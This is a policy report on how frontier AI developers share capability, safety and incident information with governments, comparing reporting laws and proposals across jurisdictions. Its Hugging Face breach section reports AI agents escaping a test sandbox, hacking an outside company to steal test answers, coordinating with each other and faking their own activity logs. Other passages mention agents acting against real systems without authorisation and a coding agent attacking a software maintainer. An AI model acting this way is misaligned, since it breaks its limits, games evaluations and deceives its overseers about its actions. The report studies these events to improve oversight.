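Total ignorance is the safest condition in both models, but it is no longer possible. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI researchers were close to it because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers can now forecast their own progress. For example, they can use pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of pretraining, to forecast how strong the model will be after that stage (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The remaining choice is between private and public knowledge, and it depends heavily on how decisive the race is.

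Nobody has measured how decisive a small lead in AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that confidence in rapid progress is a sign that competitors believe such a lead is highly decisive. Early in the Second World War, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and governments were spending heavily and taking more risks. AI has moved in a similar direction as developers have become better at predicting the gains from more computing power. Small leads have not settled the race so far, but they might if AI speeds up research enough for the leader to keep widening its lead. Publishing exact capabilities is therefore probably riskier now than it was in 2023.

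### What a developer stands to lose

The most obvious worry for companies is that rivals will learn from what they disclose. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and remarked that laboratories rarely share such data. The exchange suggests that one company's disclosure can prompt another's, at least when the figures reveal a company's progress but not its methods.

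Liability gives companies another reason to withhold information. Anyone who later sues a company could use its report of a known danger as evidence. The size of this risk depends on each country's liability law. Antitrust law can also discourage competitors from sharing information with one another.

The companies that look hardest for problems can damage their reputations by reporting what they find. The Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic after it reported its model's false tip. A company that had not searched its records would have had nothing to report and escaped the criticism. If customers and journalists judge companies only by their number of reported incidents, they will favour those that monitor their models badly.

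The company that shares information bears these losses, while much of the benefit goes to others, which creates a free-rider problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five companies each have one incident to report. A company loses 3 points by reporting, and every other company gains 1. If all five report, each gains 4 and loses 3, so each is 1 point better off than if nobody had reported. But a company that stays silent while the others report gains 4 and loses nothing. Each company does best by staying silent whatever the others do, so without a rule or a bargain nobody reports.

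Emery-Xu and colleagues found a related effect in safety work. In one version of their model, the loser of the race can also cause a disaster, so overall safety is a weighted average of both states' precautions. The more weight the loser's precautions carry, the less each state gains from taking its own, and the greater the danger. They compare this to pollution, where states have cut sulphur emissions far more than nitrogen oxides because more of the benefit of cutting sulphur stays within the country. AI is closer to this version than to a race in which only the winner can cause a disaster, since several companies run powerful models at once. Baker and colleagues describe the same difficulty. A country that secures its own AI may weaken its industry and still face the dangers from other countries' AI.

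A duty to report can solve the problem within one country. Between countries, members of an information exchange could share only with those that contribute. States can also offer information in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for winning is large, the pact works only if the gap between the two states is moderate.

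### Safety methods, capability levels and incidents

The case for sharing is strongest for safety methods. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each point of safety lowers a team's score by one point. If a shared method halved this loss for every team, it would have the same effect as doubling µ, the importance of capability relative to safety. For two fully hostile teams that start with µ = 2, the chance of disaster would fall from 33% to 8% if each knew only its own capability, and from 42% to 23% if capabilities were public.

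The gains from sharing safety methods may be smaller than they appear. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, warn that states may respond to safer technology by taking more risks with it. Some safety methods also make models more capable, so sharing them could help a rival catch up and turn a lopsided race into a close one. A test for whether a model is dangerous is therefore easier to share than a training technique that makes the model both safer and more capable.

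It is harder to judge whether developers should share their capability levels. Publishing them can make close rivals cut corners on safety, but rivals who want to slow down together need to know whether the others are keeping to the agreement. Pachocki proposes common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, that a company would not cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A neutral body could hold the exact figures and report only whether a company had crossed a limit. Announcing only large gaps between competitors would not be safe, because they would take the body's silence to mean that the race was close.

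Coe and Vaynman also see a third party as a way round the trade-off, if both sides trust it to report violations and keep everything else secret. METR has played a similar role for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That is a better result than in its later study of Anthropic's research, but METR was dealing with companies, not hostile states. The CIA infiltrated inspection teams in Iraq, and a rival government could try to do the same to an AI inspectorate.

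Incident reports usually reveal less about who is ahead. Neither race model covers them, because the teams in both models already know how much danger each cut in safety brings. Real developers don't know this, so if one reports that a common precaution has failed, the others learn that cutting corners is riskier than they thought, which should make them more careful. The free-rider problem is worse for incident reports than for safety methods, because a developer can earn credit for inventing a method but rarely for reporting an incident. If the incident involved an unrepaired flaw, a company can often report immediately what went wrong and withhold the technical details until it has fixed the flaw.

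## Published reports and confidential filings to regulators

Most of what governments and the public regularly learn about frontier models comes from developers' own reports. Some are voluntary, and laws in the European Union, China and several American states now require others. The schemes differ in who must report, what a report contains, who reads the full version and whether anyone checks it.

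To see the differences, suppose the imagined Californian company, a month before releasing a new model in September, finds that the model gives people without scientific training substantial help in planning a biological attack when its safeguards are switched off. The model refuses nearly all such requests when the safeguards are on. Every government whose citizens will use the model has an interest in both findings.

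### The Hiroshima framework

In 2023, the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers through the Hiroshima AI Process. Since February 2025, the OECD has collected companies' reports on how they follow it. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first reporting cycle. Companies answered 39 questions on subjects ranging from risk assessment to the labelling of AI-generated content. They chose how much to say and whether to describe one model or the whole company.

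By late November 2025, 24 organisations had reported, nine of them Japanese and seven American. Their reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten covered both these practices and particular models, and one focused more on specific models. Bogen and colleagues found that this freedom attracted very different organisations but made their answers hard to compare. Growth was also slow. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit, counted 25 reporting organisations on 4 May 2026 in its *Hiroshima AI Process*.

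Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a company reports at least once a year, answers every question and attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD publishes the whole report, so a company protects its secrets by leaving them out. OECD staff check that the company comes from an eligible country, that no answer is missing and that the links work, but not whether the answers are true. They can remove a company from the public list for giving inaccurate information, though someone else would probably have to discover the inaccuracy.

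Companies can report only from countries that belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that have adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so DeepSeek and Alibaba could not report from their home country.

Version 2.0, launched on 28 May 2026, separates questions for model developers from those for companies that build applications or only use AI. That should make reports easier to compare. More than 50 organisations promised to complete a report, according to the OECD (2026). They include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school.

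Under this framework, the imagined company would describe how it tests for biological risks but could leave out the results. A health ministry in Nairobi could read the report as soon as anyone else and would learn that the company runs such tests.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements are for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The transparency reports of these larger developers must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Help with a biological attack could easily qualify, so the imagined company would have to address it in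 September.

The company could black out the details on grounds of public safety. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can see that something is missing, and the state's attorney general could seek the original in a later investigation. No official approves the redactions beforehand. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, which is little for a company of this size.

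The confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services, normally due every three months, might not include the result, because they cover only internal use and the biological test concerns what customers might do. California might therefore not learn the result until the day of release, when the public does.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places similar duties on companies above the same revenue threshold. The trade publication The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the state had already opened registration for these companies. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, so New York will have staff whose regular work is to follow these companies.

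An Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect on the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in July 2026 that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. In the other two states, nobody outside the company routinely compares the published summary with the test records behind it. The audits' value will depend on the auditors' access and independence. If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, as in financial auditing, the auditor has a reason to avoid awkward findings.

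Foreign governments can read whatever developers publish under the three laws. They have no right to the redacted passages or the confidential filings.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU AI Act covers any developer that sells a general-purpose model in the Union, wherever it is based. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall under the European duties but not under SB 53.

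To fulfil these duties, a developer that signs the code of practice gives the Commission's AI Office a framework describing how it manages risk, then a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on sale. The report includes evaluation results and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office receives the report unredacted unless national security law that binds the company requires redactions. The public gets at most a summary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

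The AI Office should see the imagined company's result in September, both with and without safeguards. The national security exception could still apply, because the US government might treat detailed findings on biological weapons as classified.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had powers to enforce the Act:

1. It can demand documents and information from a developer by a deadline. Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to a fine.
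2. If the answers are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The developer must give access, which can extend to source code.
3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

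The Commission soon used the first power. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Without a power to compel answers, the office would have had to rely on those documents or keep asking for more.

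The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations in the EU, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

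### Whether the Act reaches research

Some lawyers doubt that the Commission can act on these breaches. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Both breaches happened during testing, so on this reading the companies had no obligations to the Commission for what their agents did then.

On the other side, Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act's preamble also says developers of the riskiest models should manage risk throughout a model's life, including development. Finally, under Article 2 the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach the real world. This last argument is weaker than it sounds, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and the companies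 had meant to keep their agents contained.

Whether the exclusion applies may depend on which model escaped. If the model was already on sale in Europe and the company was testing it again, the exclusion hardly fits, since it covers only work done before a model reaches the market. If the company had never sold the model, the lawyers' reading is much stronger. The Commission could still ask whether the same poor containment affects the company's products, but the company could refuse to discuss the unreleased model. The Commission would then lack information about the stage that outsiders already know least about. A court may have to settle the question, and until it does, developers have an argument for sending the Commission less information.

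### China's filings

China has separate rules for generative AI services, the labelling of AI-generated content, human-like chatbots and AI agents, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The 2023 interim measures on generative AI contain the main filing duty. Before offering the public in mainland China a service capable of influencing opinion, a company must assess the service's safety and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator.

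A technical standard sets out how companies must do the assessment. Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. Most of the risks the standard lists concern content, such as politically forbidden material, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The assessment goes to the regulator, and the public sees little more than the names of the service and the company on a list.

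Officials can also inspect a service and demand an explanation of its training data and algorithms. As in Europe, research is largely exempt, because the measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China.

The imagined American company would file nothing unless it launched there. A Chinese developer with the same result would have to show that its model refuses forbidden requests, but it probably wouldn't have to show what the model could do without its safeguards.

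| Scheme | What it would collect about the biological test | Who sees the fullest version | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima framework | how the company tests | everyone | nobody checks the substance |
| California | a summary of the results, with redactions | the company; the public sees the summary | the attorney general, after a suspected violation |
| New York, from 2027 | much the same | the company | a state office |
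| Illinois, audits from 2028 | much the same | probably the auditor | the auditor |
| European Union | the results and the reasoning behind release | the AI Office | the AI Office, which can test the model |
| China | refusals of forbidden requests | the Cyberspace Administration | the same regulator |

The AI Office is the only government body in the table that should routinely receive the full result, and it may share that result with another country's regulator only under a confidentiality agreement. The ministry in Nairobi receives only the Californian summary.

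### A comparison of 24 countries

The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, compared the readiness of 24 countries to govern frontier AI, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Researchers at Chinese institutes wrote the comparison with advice from foreign experts and Chinese companies. It does not rank countries overall. One of its 22 indicators covers disclosure, and rests on six yes-or-no questions:

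- Does a law require companies to disclose or label AI?
- Do domestic organisations publish transparency reports?
- Have any made safety commitments?
- Do they report on how they carry out those commitments?
- Has the government issued guidance or templates for disclosure?
- Has an authority supervised or enforced a disclosure duty since 2024?

Countries in the top tier, S, meet all six conditions. Tier A requires a law, either reports or commitments, and either guidance or supervision. More than 40% of the countries, or at least ten, reached tier S or A, and the comparison describes them as having "relatively stable arrangements".

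Tier A is easier to reach than this phrase suggests. A country qualifies if it requires companies to label AI-generated pictures, one local firm publishes a report on responsible AI, and a ministry issues a template. None of this would alert anyone to the biological test result. France, Germany and Italy also each get credit for the same EU law, and state laws such as California's count too. The figure is therefore an upper bound on how many countries have a working system for learning about dangerous models, and the true number is probably well below it.

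Another indicator comes closer to covering what a country without an AI developer needs. It measures whether a country exchanges risk information across borders through emergency networks, joint notices or exercises. Fewer than 30% of the countries, at most seven, reached the top two tiers.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one, and recorded each provision and its legal force. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction required developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings. Most of these governments therefore depend on reports that developers write for other audiences.

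### Forty years of unchecked declarations

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate, so its reporting system relies on members' goodwill. In 1986 the members agreed to exchange yearly declarations, and in 1991 they expanded the forms. Each state is supposed to report its most secure laboratories, biodefence research, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine factories and any past weapons programme.

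Participation has been poor. In a typical year of the 2010s, roughly 70 to 85 states sent a declaration, fewer than half of the members. The share first passed one half in the early 2020s, more than thirty years after the exchange began. States face no penalty for sending nothing. A small UN office in Geneva passes the declarations on without checking or translating them, and many states let only other members read theirs.

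The Soviet Union took part in the exchange from the start, while secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history. It omitted the programme from its declarations, and the exchange gave other states no way to detect this. Defectors exposed the programme, and Russia acknowledged it in its 1992 declaration.

AI companies have somewhat better reasons to report honestly than the Soviet Union had. Customers may ask for a company's Hiroshima report before signing a contract, and a company that publishes false information can face lawsuits. But both schemes rely on voluntary yearly forms and a secretariat that checks only whether the paperwork is in order. The treaty's record suggests that such a scheme can run for decades without ever including those with the most to hide.

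### One report for everyone

A single report that every developer sends to every government would remove much of this unevenness. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) propose that the United Nations define minimum documentation and disclosure requirements for all countries. They also propose templates for mutual recognition, under which one government would accept paperwork prepared for another. They argue that conflicting rules raise companies' costs and create loopholes, and that 118 countries are not part of any existing international initiative on AI.

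Comparison would also become easier, since a ministry with two engineers could set five companies' answers side by side. The extra cost would be small. Schwab and colleagues relay an argument that developers can sell the same model everywhere while supplying full documents in Europe and the bare minimum elsewhere, because documents are cheap compared with training. By the same reasoning, a developer that has already written the European report could send a version to Nairobi for almost nothing.

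Schwab and colleagues also cite the counterargument that Europe's code protects everyone because its safety measures apply to the model itself. This is true of safeguards built into the model, but it doesn't help a foreign government find out whether those safeguards work.

The main objection to a common report is that it would require no more than the least demanding regime does, because negotiators who need everyone's consent keep only what everyone will accept. The Hiroshima framework covers methods, while California asks for summarised results, Europe for full evaluations and China for content tests. All four could probably agree on a general account of how a company manages risk, which is roughly what the Hiroshima framework already collects. Common reporting forms are also hard to improve. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have revised theirs only twice, in 1991 and 2011,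 while a form for AI could be out of date within months.

The objection applies most strongly to mutual recognition. If the EU had to accept the common report instead of the one its own law requires, the company in the example could stop telling the AI Office what its model does without safeguards, and no government would routinely receive that result. A common minimum that leaves stricter laws in force carries much less risk, although companies would cite it when lobbying against those laws.

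Such a minimum could be short and still more useful to officials in Nairobi than a 60-page description of company policy. For each dangerous ability, a developer would state whether the model crossed an agreed threshold, whether the safeguards held in testing, who ran the tests and what the report leaves out. Only a regulator would receive the method and detailed findings, because anything sent to nearly 200 governments is likely to leak.

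The United Nations may struggle to produce even that. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for two days a year, does not negotiate binding texts, and received no new money from the UN's regular budget. The OECD could add the questions to the Hiroshima framework sooner, but Chinese developers would remain outside the framework.

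## Incident reporting across borders

Incident reports supplement a developer's regular filings by covering failures and near misses that happen after those filings are written. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for these reports, including preventing repeat failures, revealing unfamiliar risks, testing whether safeguards work and helping insurers estimate risk.

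Incident reporting has six stages. Somebody detects an event, decides whether it meets a legal definition, and sends the authorities a first notice. Investigators then look for the cause, the authorities may share what they learn with other countries, and developers ideally change how they work. An event that nobody detects, or that falls outside the definition, never reaches the later stages.

### Detection

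Developers filter requests and answers in real time, send suspicious exchanges to slower, more thorough checks, and review their logs periodically. Automatic monitoring still misses many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of cloud services running generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

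The people who could report an incident often see only part of it. A developer may see its model give someone advice on making a weapon, but not what that person does next. A hospital or police force may see the harm but not the conversation that led to it. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call this "detection asymmetry" and argue that it justifies mandatory reporting, because the developer usually sees the danger first and has the least reason to report it.

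Public databases collect some of what companies don't report. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Schwab and colleagues. But these databases rely heavily on news coverage, so their totals also rise when journalists take more interest in AI. They rarely include events that stay inside a company, though government testers can find some of these. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed 19 cases, across ten test runs, in which agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people.

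### Definitions and deadlines

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies must report a disruption of infrastructure within 2 days, a death within 10 days and any other serious incident within 15 days.

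These deadlines come from Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems, such as some medical and hiring tools. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, *Beyond Predictable Paths*, 2026). Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the AI Office instead, under the code of practice. The code adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights.

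California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

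A developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition but shortens the normal deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers. An earlier version of the act would have set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The OECD's definition is much broader, covering any event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm can be to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment, and need not be serious. The OECD built a common reporting framework around this definition, but it is a voluntary benchmark and does not require anyone to report incidents.

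| Rules | Model theft with no injury | Near miss | Harm spread thinly over many users | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | no | no | only if individual cases are serious or breach fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days |
| EU code of practice | yes, if the breach is serious | mostly no | as under the Act | 2 to 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | no | only through the deception clause | no | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
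| New York, RAISE Act | no | only through the deception clause | no | 72 hours |
| OECD framework | arguably, as harm to property | as a "hazard", not an incident | yes | none |

Model theft is the most surprising gap in the American laws. The developer and California may never learn of an injury that the stolen model causes. By the time somebody connects an injury abroad with the theft, a report will do little to prevent that injury.

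### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues tested whether a more careful set of rules would pick out the incidents that other countries need to hear about. They drew on existing AI laws and on reporting systems in health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety, and reduced 27 candidate questions to eight criteria:

1. Causation: did AI contribute to the event?
2. Scope: does an existing legal exclusion apply, for example for military use?
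3. Immediate escalation: did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take model weights, or did the developer lose control? If so, nobody has to show that harm followed.
4. Pattern: does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, assessors judge them together.
5. Harm: is it of a recognised kind, and at least level 4 on a five-level scale of severity?
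6. Spread: does containing it take international coordination?
7. Irreversibility: will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Near miss: did a narrowly averted incident expose a fault that other systems or countries may share?

An incident is escalated if countries need to coordinate a response, prompts an alert if they should share information or offer help, and is discarded if it needs no international response. The researchers applied the criteria to ten real or alleged incidents, asked what evidence would have been available at each point, and then varied the facts to see when the outcome would change.

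| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | escalated | met a condition for immediate escalation |
| Grok users made sexual images of people without consent, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | escalated | severe when judged together |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | escalated | severe when judged together |
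| Russian military intelligence used AI to mass-produce fake news | escalated | linked campaigns that crossed borders and did lasting damage |
| More than 280 pro-Kremlin websites planted disinformation for chatbots to learn | escalated | the same |
| Researchers got into an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes | alert | near miss |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | alert | limited harm, but a sign of wider risk |
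| Indian authorities broke up an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | discarded | no confirmed role for AI |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | discarded | military use |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | discarded | AI did not cause the shooting |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI. The cases of the sexual images and the ChatGPT users were harder because, under the scale's numerical descriptions, both scored 3 in several categories of harm but did not reach 4 in any. The scale had no way to add these scores up, so assessors could escalate the two cases only by judging that the combined harm was severe.

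The discarded cases also show the limits of the approach. Police investigating a poison plot may need weeks to find out whether a chatbot helped, and the first criterion excludes the case before they know. A government would probably want to know about the failure to warn before the school shooting, even though it isn't an AI incident in this sense. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases cannot cover every risk and that other assessors might have judged some differently.

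### Four faults in the current rules

Gomez and colleagues identified four faults in the design of current rules, and the test cases show what each can miss.

Most incident-reporting rules require a report only after harm is confirmed. One proposal would drop this condition when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when no single party can see both the danger and its consequences. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations already require countries to report a single case of smallpox without waiting to see whether it spreads.

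AI laws also assess incidents one at a time. Each of Grok's images might count as a moderate harm, and reporting them separately would not show that there were millions. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, known as DORA, require banks to combine computer failures that have the same root cause, but no AI law has an equivalent requirement.

Some reporting thresholds are too vague to apply, and others are too high. A developer cannot easily tell from its own data whether a model has infringed one of the EU's many fundamental-rights laws. SB 53's thresholds of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage are easy to understand but leave out a breach that causes psychological harm to 10,000 people. DORA uses several lower thresholds that a bank can measure, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses.

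Finally, the rules assume that an incident has a beginning and an end, which the psychological effects of chatbots lack. Governments would receive constant reports if every such harm triggered one, and would never hear of the problem if none did. The researchers propose setting a normal level and reporting only unusual changes, as banks do with losses from fraud. The 500,000 OpenAI users were about 0.07% of the company's weekly total. A rise to 0.09% would mean roughly 140,000 more people a week, and could trigger a report even if no single case did.

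A common baseline would first require companies to measure the same thing. OpenAI counts risk factors for psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts, whereas Anthropic has measured "disempowerment potential", which only partly overlaps with those categories. Both have published one-off studies, but a baseline needs continuous data. Until companies agree on categories, each will in effect set its own baseline.

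### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 tested these rules. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, exploited an unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers.

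Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack, announcing on 16 July that an autonomous agent had targeted it with more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to the broadcaster KQED. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own. In August, OpenAI staff told a security conference in Las Vegas that the models had worked together through message boards, as Fortune (2026) reported. A study by METR and Redwood Research, released late that month, found that about 1,200 agents discovered the message board, 700 joined the attack, and agents faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the news site Mission Local.

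OpenAI also notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief of 18 September. California's rules did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

Nobody had died or suffered physical injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which left only the clause on deception. Arnold and Llerena went through its conditions in July:

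- The agents had to deceive OpenAI. They had bypassed its restrictions, but it was not yet public whether they had tried to hide this.
- The deception had to occur outside a test designed to produce it. OpenAI was testing hacking skills, not whether its models would attack a real company, so this condition was arguably met.
- The incident had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. They thought this the hardest condition to satisfy, because the breach was a long way from mass injury.

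The faked logs greatly strengthen the case for deception, but METR and Redwood published that finding after Snow had testified. The office did not change its public position. It told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to cover every security breach that involves an AI company. The office may be right about the third condition, but Arnold and Llerena's main criticism holds. A developer has to establish deception and catastrophic risk before it must report, even though reporting is meant to uncover such things.

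Reporting near misses might have helped here. OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If it had been required to report that activity within 15 days, California would have known by mid-June, before the period from 26 June to 13 July that METR and Redwood later studied. The state might not have understood the warning or been able to act on it. But OpenAI would have had to write down what it knew, and investigators could have compared that record with what it did next.

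No outsider has published such a comparison. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of the think tank Encode AI told Mission Local that "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it" was still an open question. California's attorney general has announced an investigation, which could go further because his office can demand documents. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records, with little success.

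### Proposals for better reports

GovAI recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Sufficiently serious cases would get an independent investigation, which EU rules do not currently require. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make agents easier to trace to whoever runs them, and carry out a plan to fix the fault. They would also share lessons with the rest of the industry. To encourage early and candid reports, GovAI proposes trying out a safe harbour that gives some legal protection to companies that come forward.

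The rule on preserving data matters more for AI agents than for ordinary software. Pustozerova and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts on attacks against agents, recommend recording an agent's messages, tool use, memory reads and writes, and the tasks it passes to other agents. The EU AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, but an attack that builds up slowly can last longer than that. The Hugging Face case raises another problem, because agents can alter logs they have access to, so developers would need to store a copy where the agents cannot reach it.

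Wider reporting could also produce more reports than anyone can read. Arnold and Llerena would limit the work by asking for a simple notice first and a full report after the developer has contained the problem. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports. They would also let regulators adjust what counts as reportable, so that companies could stop reporting a type of event once it is well understood. A first notice can be very short, but current state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary even after the first notice.

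In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In October, the White House demanded immediate disclosure of incidents. The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law in September, according to Mission Local, so without new legislation, compliance probably depends on companies' willingness. Immediate disclosure also makes it more important to allow corrections, because OpenAI's first public account left out much of what investigators later found.

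### Passing reports to other countries

A report to a company's home regulator does not automatically reach the country where the harm occurred. In May 2026 autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Months later, Reuters reported a link to OpenAI that neither the company nor a regulator had disclosed to the public. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders.

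US law makes it unnecessarily hard to share incident reports across borders. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of their internal models, even though those assessments may matter most for national security. They suggest that the US government seek a confidentiality agreement with the EU, because the EU's AI Office may soon hold reports that would help protect Americans.

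Countries without a frontier developer have few reports of their own to exchange. Schwab and colleagues found that reporting duties in the twenty jurisdictions they studied mostly run through channels built for other purposes and fall on the organisations that use AI, not those that develop it. For example, a bank might report a failure to the financial regulator while a hospital reports the same fault to the health ministry. Neither authority would necessarily learn that the bank and the hospital had used the same model.

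The survey covered rules on risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibited uses and incident reporting. Eleven jurisdictions had at least one provision in each area, but only five had more than one in each. Schwab and colleagues also found the weaknesses that Gomez and colleagues had identified in European and Californian law: no way to combine small related incidents, no duty to report near misses, and no way to escalate a case because its harm would be irreversible. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample, so the ministry in Nairobi may eventually have a legal right to ask.

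At a virtual meeting of leaders on 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. Norway and Finland hosted the meeting, which involved 22 countries and the European Commission, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Participants would agree on categories of incident and what information to record, then test secure ways to collect and exchange it.

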